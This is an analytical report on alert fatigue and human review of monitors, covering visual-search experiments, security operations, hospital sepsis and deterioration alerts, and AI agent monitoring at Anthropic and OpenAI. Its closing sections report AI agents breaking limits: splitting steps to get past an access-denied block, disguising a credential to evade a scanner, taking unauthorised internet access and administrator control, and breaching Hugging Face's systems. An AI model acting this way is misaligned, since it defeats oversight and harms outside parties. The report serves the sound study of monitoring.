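Laboratory researchers can count misses directly because they place the targets themselves. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers later found the same effect in searches for driving hazards and skin lesions. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) also found it in professionals, as reported in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*.

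Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without cancer into a hospital's screening service. Fourteen radiologists shared the reading as part of their normal work. About 1% of all the mammograms in the service during this time showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test cases in a single laboratory session.

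| | Screening service, about 1% cancer | Laboratory session, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

Radiologists in the screening service missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Seven of those 15 were found by all six readers in the laboratory, so those seven were visible to people who expected to find cancers. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. The two settings also differed in ways other than the base rate, though Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the service, where the radiologists thought the patients were real.

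In a meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.80 in Hedges' g. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not measurably change (g = 0.13, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.37). In effect, reviewers have their own threshold, which rises as real failures become rarer.

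The size of that shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and Caruso and colleagues had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

A higher standard of evidence explains only part of the rise in cancers the radiologists missed. In the standard signal-detection model, raising that standard enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The rest of the increase could be chance, because there were only 50 cancers. Interruptions or shorter searches in the screening service may also have made radiologists worse at recognising cancer.

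Other researchers put more weight on lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, after an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, report that misses of rare targets are easy to reduce. If people can correct many of their misses when given the chance, some of those misses must be slips rather than failures to see the target.

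The effect seems to depend on how rare each kind of target is, as well as on the overall base rate. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches by game players looking for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, a reviewer who confirms several cases of misuse every day could still overlook the one agent that has switched off its own logging.

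These experiments all used images, and reading an agent's log is a different task. Reviewers of AI alerts also seldom learn whether a dismissal was correct. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when researchers told participants after every trial whether they had been right, because this feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Laboratory results may therefore exaggerate the effect for reviewers of AI alerts.

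### Security analysts and drift alarms

Security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks, resemble AI monitoring more closely than hospitals do, because the analysts review alerts from automated detectors and the attackers try to go unnoticed. Findings from these centres still apply to AI monitoring only by analogy, since the analysts are looking for intruders rather than a failing AI model.

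In a survey of the research, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. An analyst who read 100 of those alerts a day would see a real attack about once every 100 working days. That base rate is far lower than in most of the search experiments.

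Analysts cope with heavy alert loads by skimming alerts by severity, relying too much on their tools' severity scores, and writing blanket rules to suppress alerts. A suppression rule in effect raises the threshold for one kind of alert, often without anyone deciding that the extra misses are acceptable.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly by how far an analyst's accuracy falls during a shift. A measured fall would be direct evidence of worse decisions, but they cite only analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners to show that accuracy falls.

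There is less evidence on how teams respond to alarms about drift in a deployed model. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring and auditing machine-learning systems. Many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic or long-term use, where a team would have time to start ignoring alarms. Ignoring a drift alarm could be serious, because a model can get worse while standard measures such as processor and memory use stay normal.

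### Approving an AI agent's commands

The most direct evidence about AI monitoring comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. These prompts are like alerts from a monitor with a very low threshold, since most concern harmless actions.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands probably deserve approval, so these rates do not show that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do not approve everything by reflex, though they may have rejected those plans just because they preferred a different design.

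Anthropic also measured how often people missed dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, a model that decides which actions to block in Claude Code's "auto mode", replacing many permission prompts. The full counts are published.

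| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Stopping every command that either one flagged would have caught 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. The decline looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say that it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

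Fatigue that built up during the session also cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. The results cannot separate the four mechanisms either, because the dangerous prompt was rare, looked like the others, followed many harmless ones and interrupted people who were trying to finish something else.

The testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to how a careful engineer would treat a command that could delete her company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to working systems.

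The classifier makes mistakes too. Anthropic published error rates for an earlier two-stage version. The first stage gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. The second reasoned about anything the first flagged and could let it through.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
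| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage works like a reviewer who can only dismiss alerts. It removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses.

The 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic says that for users who already check every action carefully, switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression".

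Results from real use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less clear because another model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

### When ignoring alerts is reasonable

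A low response rate can be a sensible reaction to poor alerts. One clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts in the hospital's record system were ineffective, so staff did not rely on them and felt no fatigue. Prescribers are often right to dismiss drug alerts, and dismissing a useless one quickly leaves more time for the next. Evans and colleagues think it is usually wise to be slow to report very rare events, though perhaps not in cancer screening.

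Under the cost rule, the evidence a person should require before reporting a failure rises in proportion to the odds against one. Those odds were 99 times higher in the screening service, where 1% of cases were cancer, than in the laboratory, where 50% were. Suppose the radiologists' laboratory standard was the best one for that setting, and a miss was as bad relative to a false alarm in the service as in the laboratory. Under the standard signal-detection model, following the rule would then have led them to miss about 92% of cancers in the service. They missed 30%, so they adjusted far less than the rule recommends.

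That result is absurd as medical advice because the assumed harm from a miss is far too low for real patients. A reviewer can also give misses too little weight, even without being tired. If false alerts waste the reviewer's afternoon while the harm from a miss falls on a customer months later, dismissing nearly every alert may be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for the company.

Several findings would help to tell fatigue from a reasonable reaction:

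- If misses rise with the number of alerts while the share of real ones stays the same, the cause is probably overload, since each alert deserves as much trust as before.
- If performance recovers after a break, tiredness is the better explanation, because a learned opinion of the alerts should survive lunch.
- If reviewers react sensibly, they should give up mainly on the kinds of alert that are usually wrong. The Seoul doctors, who dismissed more than half of the relevant alerts, do not fit this well.
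- If reviewers have only raised their standard of evidence, false alarms should fall as misses rise. If misses rise and false alarms do not fall, reviewers have become worse at telling failures from sound cases.

The last finding alone would not settle the question, because a reviewer with too little time may reasonably choose to skim. Evans and colleagues and Anthropic both planted known failures among ordinary cases, which lets researchers measure misses instead of responses. Neither varied the number of alerts while keeping the share of real ones fixed. That test would show whether a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 50% is realistic.

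## Do early-warning systems reviewed by people improve outcomes?

Deaths fell in some hospitals that introduced an early-warning system but not in others. These systems combine a score, a reviewer and a team that can treat the patient. Hospitals often introduce all three at once, so few studies show which part affected deaths. To measure the score's effect, researchers have to compare patients whose scores clinicians could see with similar patients whose scores were hidden, with the same kind of team caring for both groups.

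Many researchers measure only the accuracy of early-warning systems. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* covers 11 studies of sepsis warnings, only three of which examined patient outcomes or treatment.

These systems monitor patients or clinicians, so the results apply to AI monitoring by analogy. The Epic Sepsis Model is a partial exception because it is itself a deployed AI model. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers showed that it performed poorly.

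### A sepsis model that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose medical record software runs in 56% of US hospitals and health systems, offers a model that gives each patient a new sepsis score every 15 minutes. Epic told customers that the area under the model's ROC curve was at least 0.76. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, nobody had independently validated the model for these customers.

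Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan did so in 2021, using records of 38,455 hospital stays and an alert threshold of 6. The table is calculated from their published counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%, as Habib (2021) noted in an editorial on the study. Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one who developed sepsis at any point in the stay. If they reassessed a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have needed 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

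The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's own figures were better. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom clinicians already suspect have sepsis. The area under the curve was only 0.63 with a different definition of sepsis and without the scores that came after a clinician had stepped in.

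The sepsis model added little to what staff already knew. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the patients it missed. Only 183 patients with sepsis had an alert but no timely antibiotics, so the model flagged 38 patients for each one it might have helped staff treat sooner.

The counts also imply that the model flagged about 39% of the sepsis patients whom clinicians treated in time, but only 21% of those they did not. Training a monitor on its reviewers' past decisions could plausibly produce the same pattern, in which the monitor tends to miss the cases that reviewers also miss.

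According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. It had admitted its first COVID-19 patient a few weeks earlier. Staff could see the excess alerts but not the 1,709 sepsis cases the model missed, because those cases produced no alerts.

Epic disputed the conclusions, saying that Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false alarms. It also pointed to a study at another hospital group in which deaths among sepsis patients were 4% lower with the model. Epic was right about the false alarms, but with a higher threshold the model would have missed at least the 67% of cases it was already missing.

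### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model that each health system can tune to its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, up from 0.65 to 0.84. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14%.

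Most alerts were still false, and staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began in the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%, and perhaps far fewer.

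Those sensitivities exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. Such patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so their results left out untreated sepsis. An alert could also appear correct because it had prompted those orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) avoided the second problem by running the new version at Mass General Brigham's hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82.4% of cases with a positive predictive value of 11.4%.

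The silent test also gave mixed evidence on whether the new version identifies sepsis before clinicians suspect it. The area under the curve was 0.89 overall and did not fall when Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

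Neither study tested whether the new model helped patients. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025.

### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in Northern California, designed its Advance Alert Monitor so that someone outside the ward reviews the alerts. Every hour, the software estimates each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. It raises an alert when the risk reaches 8%, a threshold that suits a hospital that considers a miss about 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

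The Kaiser system produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, or just under three per 100. A NEWS2 threshold of 5 flagged 12.3 patients per 100 each day at the Birmingham hospital that Pankhurst and colleagues studied. The Kaiser system's low alert rate comes with a sensitivity of only 49%.

Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, describes what happens after an alert:

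1. A specially trained nurse, working remotely, reviews the patient's record. Ward staff never see the score.
2. The remote nurse contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients and so is free to respond.
3. The rapid-response nurse carries out a structured assessment and calls the patient's doctor.
4. The doctor can start a rescue plan, which may include intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both.
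5. The remote nurse follows the case to make sure that staff complete the programme's steps.

After piloting the system at two hospitals, Kaiser introduced it at 19 more, one after another, between 2016 and 2019. Escobar compared patients who reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system with patients who reached the same threshold at hospitals still waiting for it. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients at hospitals with the system had died, compared with 20.4% at hospitals without it.

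The next table shows the risks with the system relative to those without it, adjusted for illness and other differences, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Patients who reached the threshold | Patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| Intensive care within 30 days | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) | 0.94 (0.89–0.99) |

The patients in the right-hand column had no alerts, so they serve as a comparison group. Their admissions to intensive care fell almost as much as those of the flagged patients, so something other than the alerts probably explains part of the drop among flagged patients. Deaths fell clearly only among the patients who reached the threshold, as we would expect if the alerts helped.

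The study still does not show how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from the response, because hospitals received the software, remote nurses, palliative care procedures and staff training as one package. Kaiser randomized the order of only the first three hospitals and chose the rest of the order for practical reasons. Escobar also found no clinically significant differences in treatments or in how often staff measured vital signs, so it is unclear what staff did that saved lives. A broader change in the hospitals' culture could account for some of the improvement.

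### TREWS and the speed of confirmation

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning system for detecting sepsis, sends alerts to the clinicians treating the patient, who have to open a page in the patient's record and enter an evaluation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts from 469,419 hospital visits, or 6.7 per 100 visits. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours.

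TREWS had a sensitivity of 82%, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The first Epic model's figure was much lower, at 12%, but it was measured differently. Clinicians judged the TREWS alerts just after seeing them, whereas the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria to the records afterwards.

Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to Physician's Weekly, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

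TREWS had correctly flagged every patient in this comparison, so the result does not show whether an alert is better than no alert. It compares patients by how quickly a reviewer responded, which was not assigned at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* mentions that patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may have had small or overwhelmed care teams, which could worsen outcomes with or without an alert.

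An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose prompt confirmation has no effect on patients. On well-staffed shifts, 12% of patients die and clinicians confirm 80% of alerts promptly. On short-staffed shifts, 20% die and clinicians confirm 40% promptly.

| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 800 patients, 96 deaths | 200 patients, 24 deaths |
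| Short-staffed shifts | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| Total | 1,200 patients, 14.7% died | 800 patients, 18.0% died |

In this example, confirmation saved nobody, yet the difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as Adams and colleagues found. The example depends on a large gap between shifts, and the researchers adjusted for as many differences between patients as they could. But factors other than staffing could also produce such a difference. Clinicians may confirm textbook cases quickly and hesitate over patients with several illnesses, who are more likely to die regardless of their care. Clinicians who answer alerts promptly may also be quicker at everything else.

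Randomised trials of sepsis alerts avoid this problem, but they are small. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two in emergency departments. In one, with 598 patients, a warning flag combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The median number of days alive and out of hospital in the following 28 rose from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial could not separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist.

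In the other trial, in Thailand, alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alert systems (confidence interval 9% to 29%). Nine of the studies also measured admissions to intensive care, which did not clearly change.

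### A score made from nurses' behaviour

CONCERN, a system for detecting patient deterioration, calculates its score from nurses' record-keeping. The score rises when nurses check a patient more often than usual, take vital signs in the middle of the night or withhold a scheduled drug, and it rises slightly more when their notes mention concern. The score therefore reflects nurses' worry, which often precedes deterioration, without requiring them to report it. Every hour, CONCERN shows the care team a green, yellow or red rating.

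Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in a trial that randomised groups of patients instead of individuals. Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025) summarises the results for 60,893 hospital stays. Patients whose teams saw the CONCERN rating had a 35.6% lower risk of death than those whose teams did not, and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. They were also 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

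This design comes much closer to isolating the effect of the score, because nurses kept records in both groups but only some teams saw the rating the software calculated from them. But the reduction in deaths is surprisingly large for a coloured rating, about twice what Kaiser achieved with its remote nurses and response teams, so the trial needs repeating elsewhere. The trial is also less precise than its number of patients suggests, because patients in the same group share staff and routines.

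Deaths fell both in the CONCERN trial and at Kaiser, but unplanned transfers to intensive care rose in CONCERN and fell at Kaiser. Transfers may have risen in CONCERN because teams moved patients in time to save them, which is another reason not to treat every unplanned transfer as a failure. An AI company that judged its monitor by how many agents its reviewers suspended would face the same ambiguity, because more suspensions could mean more failures or quicker action.

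If a red rating from CONCERN leads nurses to check a patient more often, the extra checks may keep the rating red.

### Trials that found no fewer deaths

MERIT (Hillman and colleagues, 2005), a trial of medical emergency teams in 23 Australian hospitals, is the best-known null result. Twelve randomly chosen hospitals introduced teams that staff could call when a patient had certain abnormal vital signs or when they were seriously worried about a patient. The other 11 carried on as before.

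| Per 1,000 admissions | Hospitals with the new teams | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| Cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions | 5.3 | 5.9 |

Staff called for help almost three times as often, but chance could easily have produced the difference in outcomes. One reason may be that staff often did not follow the rule. The new teams had seen only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The combined outcome also counted every unplanned intensive care admission as a failure.

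MERIT tested a response team and its calling criteria, with no computed score, so its result does not show that scores are useless. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during the trial across the two groups combined, so without a comparison group, a hospital might have credited its new team with the improvement. Escobar cites a similar finding by Chen and colleagues, who studied a rapid-response system across 292 Australian hospitals. Deaths there had already been falling and continued to fall, with an additional improvement only among low-risk patients.

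In 2014, Kollef and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a rapid-response team received computer-generated alerts for some patients and not for others. Patients with alerts had shorter stays but were no less likely to die in hospital or go to intensive care. Escobar considers this trial more rigorous than the Kaiser study, although it was much smaller and so could have missed a modest benefit.

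Bedoya and colleagues also found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions after a hospital automated NEWS. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score. Even an accurate score can't help patients if staff don't act on it, so this result may be due more to how staff responded than to the score itself.

### Warnings from a language model

In 2025 Korom and colleagues published a study of a language model that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The model reads the record during a visit and responds with green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, or red for a serious warning that the clinician has to look at before continuing. Only red warnings interrupt the clinician, who still makes the decision.

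The study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Patients' reports of how they were doing did not differ significantly.

The study had no separate response team, so the comparison isolates the effect of the warnings fairly well. However, doctors who judge care from written records may mistake better notes for better care. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, also helped run the study. Unusually, each warning was about the reviewing clinician's own work, and people may be slower to accept such a warning than one about a patient or an AI agent.

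### What each comparison can isolate

| System | Alerts | Who reviews them, and what they must do | What differed between the groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, version 1 | 18% of hospital stays | Hospital clinicians assess the patient for sepsis | No comparison of outcomes | Missed 67% of cases |
| Advance Alert Monitor | About 2.9 per 100 patients a day | A remote nurse checks the record and calls a response nurse | Score, reviewers and response together | 16% lower risk of death |
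| TREWS | 6.7 per 100 visits | The treating clinician enters an evaluation | Speed of confirmation, not randomised | 18.7% lower risk of death with prompt confirmation |
| CONCERN | A colour rating every hour | The care team sees the rating and decides what to do | Whether the team saw the rating | 35.6% lower risk of death |
| MERIT | 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions | Ward staff call a team, which comes to the patient | Response team and calling criteria | No clear difference |
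| Penda Health | Green, yellow or red during a visit | The clinician must look at red warnings | Whether the clinician had the tool | Fewer errors, no clear difference for patients |

The alert rates are not directly comparable, since some are based on patients and others on visits or days. Even so, a low alert rate is not enough to explain success. Kaiser's reviewers also had a defined task and a team ready to respond, and no study has tested the same score with and without them.

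Kollef's trial and CONCERN both varied whether clinicians received the computer's warning, but only CONCERN found fewer deaths. This may be because CONCERN gave doctors new information by passing on the worry of nurses who had spent the day with the patient. A score based on vital signs and test results mostly repeats what the team could already read in the record. The trials also differed in size, hospitals and date, so this explanation is only a guess. Researchers could test it by giving some wards a score based on vital signs and others a score based on nurses' behaviour, with the same response team for both.

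## What happened when AI developers' monitors raised alerts and people judged them?

Developers seldom publish what their staff do with alerts, but OpenAI has described several cases involving its own AI agents and ChatGPT users. These cases are direct evidence about AI monitoring, although much of that evidence is OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

### Seven alerts a day

In March 2026, OpenAI disclosed how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. When an agent finishes a session, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the full record, including the agent's reasoning and commands. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the monitor does this within 30 minutes, gives the session a category and a severity level, and passes suspicious cases to staff.

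In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own).

There were about a thousand moderate alerts in five months across tens of millions of sessions, or between one in 20,000 sessions and one in 90,000. Even the strict threshold in the example of 100,000 sessions flagged far more often, at about one session in 900. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one properly, so alert fatigue seems unlikely. The more likely problem with such a high threshold is missed failures.

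Tarre does not report how many of the 1,000 alerts pointed to a real problem, so the positive predictive value is unknown. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which employees deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the system, so fewer than 1,000 incidents, perhaps far fewer, must have arisen in ordinary work.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is reassuring only if the monitor can recognise scheming. A monitor that can't recognise it would also have raised none, and a scheming model would be trying to look harmless.

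Some alerts were clearly useful. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting its work into small steps so that no single step looked suspicious. It eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

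### Why agreement with employees is a weak test

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, along with others that people might have overlooked. The failures that employees reported were probably the easiest to notice, so this result doesn't show that the monitor's sensitivity was 100%.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there were 200 real failures. Fifty were conspicuous, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, and 150 were subtle. Employees reported 20 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor flagged all 50 conspicuous failures but only 30 of the subtle ones.

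| | Real failures | Flagged by the monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by employees | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Conspicuous but unreported | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Subtle | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 80 | 40% |

Both of OpenAI's statements would be true of this monitor, even though it missed three in five failures. It flagged everything that employees reported and found 60 more failures.

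If employees were equally likely to notice any kind of failure, the share of their reports that the monitor flagged would be a fair estimate of its sensitivity. Even then, a small number of reports would leave the estimate imprecise. A monitor that flagged all ten of ten reports could still have a true sensitivity of about 70%.

OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor missed in real use. In a separate test, an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and the latest monitor performed perfectly. Planting known failures is the right kind of test, but OpenAI said this test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects.

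### A monitor that pauses the agent

A monitor that reads a session only after it ends can't prevent any of the agent's actions. OpenAI had designed a model to work alone for very long periods. Employees who tried it saw it take unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, so the company paused access and built a monitor that could interrupt the agent as it worked.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why checking each action separately was not enough. In one session, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, and the model then disguised the credential so the scanner no longer recognised it. Each step in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the result. The new monitor therefore follows the whole session. If it detects a possible attempt to bypass a limit, it can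 pause the session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alert was false.

This arrangement differs from the March one in two ways that matter for override. The session stays paused unless the reviewer decides to resume it, so an unread alert stops the agent. The reviewer is also the person who gave the agent its task.

The user knows what they authorised, just as a ward nurse knows which score is normal for a familiar patient. But the user wants the task finished, which may make them too quick to let the model continue. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands in their permission prompts. OpenAI does not report how often users let the model continue or how often they were right.

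To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. This result is encouraging but probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI built it in response to incidents like these. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

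The severity labels also deserve some caution. One low-severity miss was a command that would have tried to end every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The low rating partly reflects luck if OpenAI gave it because the command did no damage.

OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Doing both would normally require more accurate scoring rather than a higher threshold. OpenAI doesn't report miss or false alarm rates from before or after the change.

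### The alerts before the Hugging Face breach

On the day OpenAI published that account, its staff were discovering that other safeguards had failed. Agents in an internal evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The evaluation tested whether models could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for customers. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so the case involves AI monitoring but not a product in public use.

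OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a history of the warnings that staff received.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and instances of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | OpenAI describes no halt to the work |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
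| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, took it offline and fixed some weaknesses |
| 7 July | None reported | Evaluations resumed |
| 11–13 July | None reported | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the evaluation and connected it to the breach the next day |

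The alert on 27 June was correct. Staff investigated it, found the source, and let the evaluation continue. One plausible reason is that the evaluation required agents to attack computer systems, so signs of an attack had an innocent explanation. But knowing that an evaluation caused the alert does not show whether its agents were staying within their limits.

By 5 July, staff had much stronger evidence and did more about it. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' improvised message board or understand its significance, although the responders on 27 June had found it. Different groups seem to have judged different pieces of the evidence. The warnings were stronger evidence together than any one was alone, but someone had to see them all to recognize this.

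The breach itself appears to have been a failure of detection. OpenAI reports no alert between 11 and 13 July for reviewers to judge, and the alert that led it to its own agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A better decision on 27 June might still have prevented the breach.

The monitoring figures from March don't rule out this kind of gap. OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of traffic from its internal coding agents was outside its monitoring. But it had focused this monitoring on employees' coding work and paid less attention to research evaluations, so the figure doesn't show how much other activity went unmonitored.

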